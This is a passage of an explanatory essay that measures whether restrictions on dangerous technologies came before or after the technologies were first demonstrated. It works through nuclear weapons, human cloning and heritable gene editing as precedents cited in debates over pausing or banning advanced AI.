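# Did societies restrict dangerous technologies before or after they were first demonstrated?

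## What counts as a demonstration and what counts as a restriction

Scientists and governments sometimes hold back a technology because they think it too dangerous or too immoral to pursue. They may pause their own experiments, refuse to fund other people's, pass a law or sign a treaty. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) cite these episodes as precedents. They argue that if societies could hold back human cloning, a technology's power alone does not make it unstoppable. The strength of this argument depends on when each restriction came, which lists of precedents rarely include. Some restrictions came before anyone had shown that the technology worked, and others came after people had lived with it for years.

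The argument reached a wide public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Failing that, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium, a temporary halt meant to last until developers meet certain conditions. "Society has hit pause on other technologies," they wrote, and they gave four examples in a footnote: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that pass to a person's descendants), gain-of-function research (experiments that give a virus or other pathogen new abilities) and eugenics.

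Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed whether anyone had done such a thing before and added a fifth example, the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At Asilomar they prohibited certain experiments and wrote safety rules for others. The work then went ahead, and the institute's staff recommended the example for that reason, arguing that stepping back can build trust and speed up progress later. Asilomar therefore supports a somewhat different argument from human cloning, which nobody cites as a pause that helped research proceed. The four examples in the footnote also differ from one another. Governments practiced eugenics, including compulsory sterilization, for decades before they abandoned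 it, whereas nobody has publicly demonstrated a cloned human being.

### Why the order matters

Once a technology has been demonstrated, its opponents are asking people to give up a working method rather than a prospect, and that method may already have owners, customers and trained staff. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, thinks it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to prevent its spread, because once a technology exists, other countries have a design to copy and good evidence that the benefits are real. He calls his own nuclear evidence mixed. He counts about ten countries with nuclear weapons and says only the United States and France developed them independently. That fits the idea that copying is easier than inventing. But many more countries could have built the bomb and did not, so restraint is still possible after a demonstration.

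Legislators who ban a technology before it is demonstrated have to describe something they have never seen. This has already caused difficulty with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that they can do so safely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills to ban it in both the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders made the American proposal, which combined a permanent ban with a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Two months later, Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’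 ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the bill would come after the demonstration, even though it was aimed at a future technology.

Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, wants superintelligence banned before it is demonstrated. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he recalls that some physicists worried, before the first nuclear test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation, judged the danger extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He argues that nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. His case assumes that the first superintelligence could itself be the disaster, so a ban that waits for a demonstration could come too late. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of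 safety*, puts particular weight on having the option to restrain development if stronger evidence of danger arrives, which he calls "building the brakes." Cases in which people gave up a technology they had never had would support Browne's position, while Carlsmith can also draw on cases in which people stopped soon after seeing evidence of danger.

Existing catalogs of restraint do not sort cases by whether the restriction came before or after the first demonstration. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* selects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) lists nuclear technologies, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans together as things on which societies have set limits. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, gives a much longer list in Verfassungsblog's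 *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, which was never built, and the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era, which ended after states signed treaties. Maas also warns that people mostly forget weapons that were never built, and that later observers tend to assume those weapons would never have worked. That assumption is sometimes correct, so it is hard to tell whether restricting a technology before its demonstration held anything back.

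### Four levels of demonstration

A demonstration is an event that shows a capability works. Most technologies are shown to work in stages, and the atomic bomb went through four, so the term alone doesn't determine which date to use.

A *precursor result* is a success in a simpler or related system that makes the feared capability look near. For the atomic bomb, this was the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, which showed that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy. A *proof of principle* shows that the technique works in the laboratory, though not yet in the form people fear or want. For the bomb, this was the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team at the University of Chicago produced in December 1942 in a stack of graphite and uranium that could never have served as a weapon. A *full demonstration* shows the feared or wanted capability itself, as the Trinity test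 in New Mexico did on July 16, 1945. *First use* is the first application outside testing, whether on patients, in war or in commercial service. The bomb was first used at Hiroshima, three weeks after Trinity.

People may try to restrict a technology at any of these levels. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them examine the years from 1938 to 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had one. During part of that time, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, in a study that Hatz summarizes, judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. Dating nuclear restraint from the treaties of the 1960s leaves out Szilárd, although he was trying to do what advocates of an early ban on superintelligence want done now.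 Secrecy also affects what a demonstration can lead to. The United States kept Trinity secret, and most of the world learned from the news of Hiroshima that the bomb worked.

First harm needs its own date because it can occur at any of the four levels or at none. An accident may injure a laboratory worker at the proof of principle, while the harm from a medical treatment may appear only years after first use. In the nuclear case, the first test ban addressed fallout from testing, which required no further use in war, rather than the destruction of Hiroshima. Its original signatories sought "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances," according to the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016).

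### Three ways to describe a restriction

A restriction is any rule or agreement to abstain that limits research, development or use. Restrictions differ in how binding they are, what they limit and whom they cover, so the date of a restriction means little until all three are clear.

Restrictions vary in formal force. The weakest is an appeal, which limits nothing unless people heed it. Voluntary pauses, funding conditions and guidelines come next, and statutes and treaties are the strongest. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, uses the usual legal division between soft law, such as standards and norms, and hard law, such as regulations. A funding condition falls between the two, since it binds only those who take the money. Restrictions with more formal force do not always have more effect. Heninger points out that the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing biological weapons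 and went on developing them. He also notes that no law explicitly forbids geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, but opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even research on it.

A restriction may apply to research, development or use, and a rule on one can leave the others unaffected. The 2023 letter called for a pause in development only. The institute's staff explained that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research, or to the use of systems already on the market. They suggested limiting the pause to training runs above some threshold of computation.

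A restriction may cover one laboratory, one country or most countries, and the sources disagree about how much coverage is enough. Aguirre holds that developers can generally get around a local prohibition by moving, so a ban on a dangerous technology has to be international. Heninger thinks they mostly don't move. Innovation in an industry tends to cluster in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys a cluster, it typically does not reappear abroad. His main example is nuclear power, where American rules made new plants uneconomical and countries that still build them use designs from before 1970. But a reactor industry is harder to move than a software company, and Heninger concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than other work.

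### The lag, with a nuclear example

Once both events have a date, the interval between them is simple to state:

lag = date of restriction − date of demonstration

The lag is positive when the demonstration came first and negative when the restriction did. A restriction is *pre-emptive* if it was adopted before the full demonstration of what it restricts.

Restrictions on nuclear testing clearly came after the first demonstration. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963, 18 years after the Trinity test and one day short of 18 years after Hiroshima. According to the National Archives, the treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal unless their debris crossed a border. The treaty entered into force on October 10. Using that date instead adds about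 two months, which is trivial here but could reverse the order of two events in the same year.

By contrast, the Outer Space Treaty restricted nuclear weapons in space before any state had stationed one there. It opened for signature on January 27, 1967, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, and its parties agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on the moon or station them elsewhere in space. FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* groups it with other agreements that tried to keep nuclear weapons out of areas "hitherto free of them," such as Antarctica. The lag has no final value because the event the treaty forbids has not happened. If a state put a bomb into orbit at the end of 2026, the lag would be about minus 60 years.

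| Demonstration | Restriction | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, 1938 (precursor result) | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | about 25 years |
| Chain reaction in Chicago, 1942 (proof of principle) | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | about 21 years |
| Trinity test, 1945 (full demonstration) | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 years |
| Hiroshima, 1945 (first use) | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 years |
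| First satellite, 1957 (precursor result) | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | about 9 years |
| Nuclear weapon stationed in orbit (has not happened) | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | negative, no figure yet |

Nuclear weapons therefore support both sides of the argument, depending on what one counts. The superpowers had already tested them in space before the Outer Space Treaty, according to The Planetary Society's *What is the Outer Space Treaty?*, so the undemonstrated step they gave up was keeping a bomb there. The date of the restriction also depends on the definition, because the Partial Test Ban Treaty had already prohibited nuclear explosions in outer space. Anyone who counts that as the first limit on nuclear weapons there would date the restriction to August 1963, more than three years earlier.

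The treaty still allows ballistic missiles to carry nuclear warheads through space on the way to their targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. The superpowers therefore gave up orbital bombs, which they had not built, but kept the missiles they already had. This fits Heninger's view that prevention is easier than removal. It fits equally well with the possibility that orbital bombs offered little that missiles did not already provide, in which case the signatories had given up almost nothing.

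### The six technologies

The same measurement is possible for six other technologies, which range from one banned before anyone had done it to one banned when the public already knew it well. Eugenics was on the letter's list but is excluded here because it was a policy that states could carry out with existing methods, so it had no first demonstration that could be dated.

Human cloning would produce a child with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person, usually by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Heritable gene editing alters the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo in a way that later generations can inherit. Blinding laser weapons aim a beam at soldiers' eyes to blind them permanently. Recombinant DNA techniques join genes from different organisms and copy them inside a living cell, often a bacterium. Gain-of-function research,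 in its most disputed form, makes a dangerous virus spread more easily between mammals so that scientists can study how a pandemic might begin. In supersonic flight over land, an aircraft travels faster than sound and creates a shock wave that people below hear as a boom.

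## Restricted before it was done: human cloning

Human cloning is the first precedent listed in the 2023 letter, and legislators restricted it earliest of the six technologies. Two parliaments banned it before anyone had cloned an adult mammal of any species. Nobody has verifiably cloned a person since, but whether early prohibition succeeded depends on what people would have done without the bans.

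### How nuclear transfer works

Nearly every cell in an animal's body holds a complete copy of the animal's DNA, but a skin cell uses only the genes that skin needs. To clone an adult, biologists have to make the nucleus of a specialized cell act like the nucleus of a newly fertilized egg. They call the method somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg, a sperm or their precursors.

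Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, described the cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep. They grew udder cells from a six-year-old ewe in a dish. For five days they cut the serum that feeds such cells to a twentieth of its usual concentration, so that the cells stopped dividing and entered a resting state. The team suspected that an egg could reset the DNA of a resting cell more easily. They then removed the chromosomes from unfertilized eggs of ewes of another breed and used electrical pulses to fuse each egg with an udder cell. The pulses also started the egg developing, as a sperm would. The embryos grew for six days in the tied-off oviduct of a sheep, and the team then moved the ones that had developed far enough into surrogate mothers.

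With human cells, the same steps could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a woman's womb to develop into a child. In research cloning, which supporters usually call therapeutic cloning, scientists stop the embryo's growth after several days and take out its stem cells, which can develop into any tissue. They hope to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept because it would carry the patient's own DNA. Human Genetics Alert, a British campaign group, objected to research cloning on the grounds that once British scientists had worked out how to make viable cloned embryos, others abroad could use the technique to make babies.

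### Laws that came before Dolly

The Australian state of Victoria prohibited cloning in its Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act of 1984, six years after the birth of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. According to *The Syngamy Debate* (2021), the act was the first law specifically on IVF and embryo experiments. Most of its provisions took effect in August 1986, according to Bartels's *The Moral Costs of IVF Research*. The act did not define cloning. The parliamentary debates suggest that members meant the production of many identical people. But biologists also use the word for copying a single cell or gene, and legal commentators soon pointed out that the act might have outlawed ordinary laboratory work.

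Germany and Britain acted on very little evidence when they passed their laws in 1990. Biologists had raised tadpoles from the skin cells of adult frogs by 1975, but had not reported that any became frogs. In December 1984 the embryologists James McGrath and Davor Solter, who had been transferring nuclei between mouse embryos, concluded in *Science* that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible." Others soon proved them wrong by cloning sheep and cattle from the cells of early embryos, but copying an adult still seemed out of reach in 1990.

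The German parliament defined the offense by its outcome. Under section 6 of the Bundestag's *The Embryo Protection Act* (1990), anyone who artificially causes a human embryo to develop with the "same genetic information" as another embryo, fetus or person, living or dead, faces up to five years in prison. Placing such an embryo in a woman carries the same penalty. But the act may not cover cloning by nuclear transfer. Section 8 describes an embryo as a fertilized egg, or as a cell taken from an embryo that could itself develop into an individual, and nuclear transfer does not involve fertilization. The cloned embryo also inherits a little mitochondrial DNA from the egg, so its genetic information is not quite the same as that of the person who supplied the nucleus. Lawyers still disagree about whether the act covers research cloning, according to DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research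 in Germany*.

The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibited a specific method of cloning. It barred the licensing authority from permitting anyone to replace the nucleus of "a cell of an embryo." The technique that worked in sheep replaces the nucleus of an egg, before there is any embryo.

### Dolly and the response

Wilmut and colleagues fused 277 eggs with udder cells. Twenty-nine grew into transferable embryos, which the team placed in 13 ewes. One ewe became pregnant and gave birth to one lamb. The experiment also used cells from a fetus and an embryo. Across all three groups, 62 percent of the fetuses seen on ultrasound did not survive, compared with about 6 percent after natural mating. The lamb cloned from an udder cell was born in July 1996, but the public learned of it only seven months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Report Cloning Adult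 Mammal*.

Dolly the sheep was a precursor result for human cloning. Her birth showed that the DNA of an adult mammal's cell could still direct the growth of a whole animal, but not that the method would work in people. Researchers quoted in Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* were unsure whether it would work in any other species.

President Bill Clinton restricted human cloning before anyone had shown it could be done. On February 24, 1997, he gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to review cloning, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). On March 4, five days after the paper's publication date, he barred all federal agencies from funding the cloning of human beings. Clinton explained in *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) that existing limits on embryo research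 did not cover every agency, or explicitly cover embryos intended for a womb. He also asked private laboratories to hold back voluntarily. The directive cut no existing funding, since Clinton acknowledged the same day that the government was not funding such work, AP reported. Harold Varmus, the director of the National Institutes of Health, told reporters that the "nightmarish possibilities" people feared were extremely unlikely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*.

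In June 1997, the commission concluded that it was unacceptable at that time for anyone to try to create a child by nuclear transfer, mainly because of the danger to the child. It recommended a federal ban that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

Other governments sought a permanent ban. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization, opened for signature a protocol against creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It was the first binding international ban, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany signed. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001. Almost every government was willing to ban reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning too, and Britain and other countries with research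 programs refused. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity," a phrase that each side could interpret in its own way.

| Restriction | Date | What it limited | Lag from Dolly's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
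| Victoria's infertility act | 1984 | "cloning," undefined | about −12 years |
| Britain's embryology act | November 1990 | replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell | about −6 years |
| Germany's Embryo Protection Act | December 1990 | embryos genetically identical to another human | about −6 years |
| US funding directive | March 1997 | federal money | 5 days |
| Council of Europe protocol | January 1998 | reproductive cloning, in ratifying states | about 10 months |
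| Britain's reproductive cloning act | December 2001 | placing a cloned embryo in a woman | almost 5 years |
| United Nations declaration | March 2005 | nothing binding | 8 years |

The full demonstration would be the birth of a cloned child. That has not happened, so all of these lags are negative and their final lengths are unknown.

Congress has never passed its own ban on human cloning. America's Best History, a popular history site, reproduces a bill that Representative Vernon Ehlers introduced the day after Clinton's directive. That bill and its successors failed. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to outlaw both research and reproductive cloning, but the Senate approved neither bill. Federal limits are only partial. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a rider that Congress attaches to the budget each year, bars the health department from funding research that creates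 or destroys human embryos. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has maintained since 1998 that nobody may attempt to clone a person without its permission. More than a dozen states have their own bans. In the other states, a privately funded clinic would still face the FDA's stated requirement.

### The gap in Britain's law

British officials thought that a 1990 act already let them prevent reproductive cloning. Nobody could work on human embryos without a license, and the licensing authority could refuse every application to clone a person. In January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that let the authority license research cloning, and the Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged them in court. The act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete." The group argued that a cloned embryo has never been through fertilization, so the authority had no power over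 it.

On November 15, 2001, Mr Justice Crane ruled in favour of the cloning opponents who had brought *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. Klotzko explained in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain?* that the ruling left cloning unregulated, because it removed both the legal basis for allowing research cloning and the means of prohibiting reproductive cloning. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, had been announcing plans to clone babies, and Spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001) described talk of him slipping into the country to treat British women.

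The government introduced a bill on November 21. The House of Lords took it through every remaining stage in one day, and the House of Commons did the same three days later, according to the Department of Health's official notes, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*. The bill became law on December 4, 19 days after the ruling. Under the UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, anyone who places in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" can go to prison for up to ten years.

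The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. The lawyer Emily Jackson defended that outcome in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, arguing that nobody in 1990 imagined an embryo without fertilization, so Parliament could not have meant to leave such embryos out. A critic in Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* replied that Parliament knew what cloning was and had meant to ban it outright, citing the clause on replacing nuclei as proof. That clause does show that legislators had thought about cloning, but they had the wrong procedure in mind, which is a common risk of writing a rule before a technology is demonstrated. Since the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the law has instead described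 the embryos that doctors may place in a woman, which must come from an egg and a sperm, so it no longer has to anticipate every other way of making one.

### Has anyone cloned a person?

Biologists went on to clone mice, cattle, pigs, cats and dogs, but human cells proved much harder. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo-suk, of Seoul National University, reported that he had extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos, which would have been the proof of principle for human cloning. Scientists accepted the results for almost two years, but in January 2006 a university panel found that he had fabricated them, and *Science* retracted both papers.

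The first real demonstration of human embryo cloning came in stages. In January 2008 Stemagen, a company in California, announced that it had grown five cloned embryos from adult skin cells. Its scientists then destroyed the embryos to confirm where the DNA came from. In May 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov and his colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos for the first time, using skin cells from a fetus and an infant. Other teams did the same with adult cells a year later.

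In January 2018, a team in Shanghai reported cloning monkeys, the nearest stand-in for people. The team placed embryos made from fetal cells in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. When it used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates produced only two live births, and both infants soon died. In 2024, Chinese researchers reported that a cloned rhesus monkey had lived for more than two years. They had replaced the tissue in the embryo that forms the placenta.

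A few people have claimed to have gone further. In 1978 the journalist David Rorvik published a book about a millionaire who had supposedly had himself cloned, but the publisher later conceded that the story was untrue. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. Antinori and the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos spoke of cloned pregnancies. None of them presented a child for DNA comparison with a donor, which would have settled the matter in a few days. As of late 2026, nobody has verified a human clone.

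### Did the bans keep people from cloning?

There is little evidence that government bans were what prevented human cloning in the first sixteen years after Dolly. No laboratory could derive stem cells from a cloned human embryo before 2013, let alone establish a pregnancy, and Hwang's failure suggests that this was not for lack of ambition. The bans could have made a decisive difference only later, perhaps from 2013 and more plausibly from 2018, when the births of cloned monkeys suggested that a skilled team might succeed in people.

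The rival explanation is that cloning people was never attractive enough to need banning. Hi-News.ru's *Почему ученые до сих пор не клонировали человека* (2026), a Russian popular science article, argues that the procedure is dangerous, inefficient and of no use to anybody, and that this was a bigger obstacle than ethics or law. Each claim has some truth to it. Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, still describes cloning as inefficient and costly. Infertile couples, the most likely customers, could use donated eggs and sperm, and from the early 1990s doctors could inject a single sperm into an egg, which let many men with very few sperm become fathers. Cloning also could not give bereaved parents their dead child back, because the clone would be a different child.

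Inefficiency alone does not stop people, as the trade in cloned animals shows. In September 2026 researchers in Chile cloned a polo pony, and *What's horned, fluffy, and ethically dubious?* (Yeung, 2026) reported on scientists cloning yaks in Tibet. Breeders accept the failed pregnancies and dead newborns because the animals are worth it to them, but doctors would not accept the same losses among women and babies. The danger of cloning people and the prohibition on it are therefore not really separate explanations. The danger was the main reason Clinton's commission gave for wanting a ban, and it deters only those who already think such harm unacceptable or expect to be punished for it.

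Some scientists with the relevant skills have explained why they did not try to produce a cloned child. Samuel Wood, who ran Stemagen and donated his own skin cells for its embryos, said that using the technique to make a child would be both unethical and illegal. *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse* (Castro, 2026) reports that the scientists behind the Chilean pony said cloning humans would not be complicated and that "the only limitation is ethical." They probably underestimate the difficulty, since the cow they cloned in 2008 died at three months old, but both statements are evidence that professional norms mattered. So is the absence of any verified human clone from the United States, which has no federal ban, many wealthy patients and a large private fertility industry. State laws and the FDA may account for some of that absence. Stigma probably accounts for more,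 since a doctor who tried it would risk a career even where no statute applied. Stigma may also have kept demand low, in which case weak demand is partly a result of restraint and not a separate explanation for the lack of clones. As Maas warns about forgotten weapons, people easily conclude that nobody wanted a technology because nobody built it.

Research cloning had eager supporters, so it provides a rough check on whether early bans last even when people want them lifted. The Australian Parliament's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* made it an offense to create a cloned human embryo for any purpose. Four years later, the same parliament voted to let scientists do so under license. In March 2007, the government of Victoria, the state that had banned cloning before anyone else, introduced a bill to allow the same while keeping its ban on reproductive cloning, according to the Parliamentary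 Library Research Service (2007). The ban on reproductive cloning lasted, but few scientists or patients were asking for it to be lifted.

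## Restricted, then done anyway: heritable gene editing

Legislators began to ban heritable gene editing at about the same time as human cloning, sometimes in the same law. Germany's 1990 act, for example, also made it a crime to alter DNA that a child would inherit. Unlike the cloning bans, the bans on heritable gene editing have faced a known violation. In 2018, a scientist in China announced that he had produced gene-edited children, despite a 1997 international treaty and 2003 Chinese rules against such work. But the treaty did not apply in China, and the Chinese rules carried no criminal penalty, so what his experiment proves is debatable.

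### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Doctors already edit patients' genes, but only in somatic cells, which do not pass DNA to children. In 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease, its first approval of a therapy that uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a boy born in 2024 with a rare, potentially fatal metabolic disorder. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a treatment for him alone that rewrote a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. If an edit like that goes wrong, it probably harms only the patient, but even if it works, he could still pass the original mutation to his children.

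Germline editing has no such limit, because an edit to a one-cell embryo can reach every cell of the body that grows from it, including those that produce eggs or sperm. But the edit can be passed on only if a doctor uses the embryo to start a pregnancy. Some countries therefore allow scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory if they destroy them within 14 days, but forbid anyone to make a child from one.

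CRISPR usually combines an enzyme called Cas9 with a short strand of RNA that guides it to a matching stretch of DNA. Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell repairs the break. Most often the cell rejoins the cut ends but gains or loses a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene. Less often it copies a template that scientists have supplied in the hope of correcting a mutation. Disabling a gene is therefore much easier than correcting one. Cas9 may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, or edit them in different ways. Because of this variation, called mosaicism, a doctor who tests a few cells cannot be sure about the rest.

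### Rules written before anyone had edited a human embryo

The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on April 4, 1997, nine months before it added the protocol on cloning. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Countries that ratify the convention promise to provide penalties in their own laws, and no international body can inspect clinics or prosecute scientists. By 2022, 29 countries had ratified it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). China, the United States, Britain and Germany had not, though Britain and Germany have national laws against heritable editing.

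In 2003, China's health ministry issued technical standards for fertility clinics that prohibited genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. That year, the health and science ministries also issued ethical guidelines for research on embryonic stem cells. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, cite those guidelines as the rule that the 2018 experiment broke, and point out that a violation led to no specific charge or sentence. Officials could often do no more than issue a warning or a notice of criticism. They relied on hospital ethics committees to stop improper work, but many committee members had no relevant training.

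*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists China with India, Ireland and Japan among countries that forbade heritable gene editing through guidelines, which are harder to enforce and easier to change than laws. Still, the prohibition was already widespread. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey of 14 countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells, 13 of which prohibited germline modification.

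### The first edited embryos and the rules of 2015

Chinese scientists produced the first gene-edited monkeys in 2014. In April 2015, *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues) described the first attempt to edit human embryos. The team, at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, used eggs fertilized by two sperm. IVF clinics discard these because they never develop normally in the womb, though they can grow for several days in a dish. The team targeted HBB, a gene whose mutations cause the blood disorder beta thalassemia.

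Cas9 had cut the gene in 28 of the 54 embryos the team could analyze, but only four showed repair from the supplied template. In seven, the cell had instead copied a similar gene next to HBB, which introduced unwanted changes. The edited embryos were mosaic. Cas9 had also cut DNA in the wrong places, including two where the team had detected no cuts using the same guide in a laboratory cell line. Liang and colleagues concluded that clinical use might be premature. This was a precursor result because it showed that CRISPR could cut a chosen gene in a human embryo, but the embryos used could not have become children.

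*Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper, according to Zou and colleagues, and many Western scientists thought the team should not have done the work. Two new restrictions followed within eight months.

One restriction came from the US Congress, which in December 2015 added a rider to the federal budget that bars the FDA from acknowledging any application involving an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. Anyone who wants to test a gene therapy on people in the United States must apply to the FDA, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Under the rider, an application involving such an embryo is treated as never received, so the 30 days never begin. This prevents both private companies and federally funded scientists from running a trial. The rider does not stop privately funded laboratory research or apply abroad, and it lapses unless Congress renews it every year.

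The other restriction was an appeal from scientists. That same month, the American, British and Chinese academies held the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington. Its organizing committee called any clinical use of germline editing irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. David Baltimore, who had helped organize the Asilomar meeting of 1975, sat on the committee with Lovell-Badge, and the two defend its statement as a guidepost in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*. But the committee could not withdraw anyone's license or funding, and it had no way to find out what laboratories were doing.

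The research continued, and in 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who had led the work on stem cells from cloned embryos, reported with his colleagues that they had corrected a mutation for an inherited heart disease in viable human embryos. This was the proof of principle if the cells had really made the repair, which other biologists questioned.

### He Jiankui's experiment

HIV usually enters a cell through a protein called CCR5. A small share of people, mostly of European descent, inherit two copies of the CCR5 gene that lack the same 32 letters, and most strains of the virus cannot infect them. In 2016 a Chinese team tried to put this protective version of the gene into non-viable embryos. *Human germline editing*, a later paper by members of the team, reports that they had little success and that the edited embryos were mosaic.

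He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, set out to disable the CCR5 gene in embryos that would become children. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected sperm into each egg, injected CRISPR just afterward, and later placed edited embryos in two women. One gave birth to twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, in the autumn of 2018. The other had a baby in 2019.

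The medical case for the experiment was weak. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, HIV specialists quickly objected that doctors can already prevent a father from infecting his child without gene editing. The girls were healthy embryos before the experiment, which could at most protect them from a virus they might encounter later in life.

The twins may not have gained resistance to HIV. According to He Jiankui's own data, neither has the natural 32-letter deletion. Nana is missing four letters from one copy of the gene and has an extra letter in the other, which probably disables both copies. Lulu lost 15 letters from one copy but kept a normal version of the other, so she is probably not resistant. The data also suggested that the embryos were mosaic. Nobody had tested whether these new variants block the virus, and no journal has published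 the work. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that important details of the procedure are still unclear.

The births were nevertheless both the full demonstration of heritable editing and its first use, because they showed that an edited embryo could become a living child. People can test a bomb before using it in an attack, but they can't show that an edited embryo will grow into a healthy person without creating that person.

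He Jiankui had planned a publicity campaign, with videos and an exclusive interview for the Associated Press. *MIT Technology Review* reported the trial first, on November 25, 2018, after its reporter found an entry for it in a Chinese registry. The second summit on gene editing was about to open in Hong Kong, and its organizers had invited He Jiankui to speak without knowing what he had done. They kept him on the program, and about 400 people heard him in the hall while more than a million watched online. Baltimore, who chaired the committee, then told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community." Several American scientists had known of the plans or the pregnancy, and although some had tried to talk He Jiankui out of it, none had made it public.

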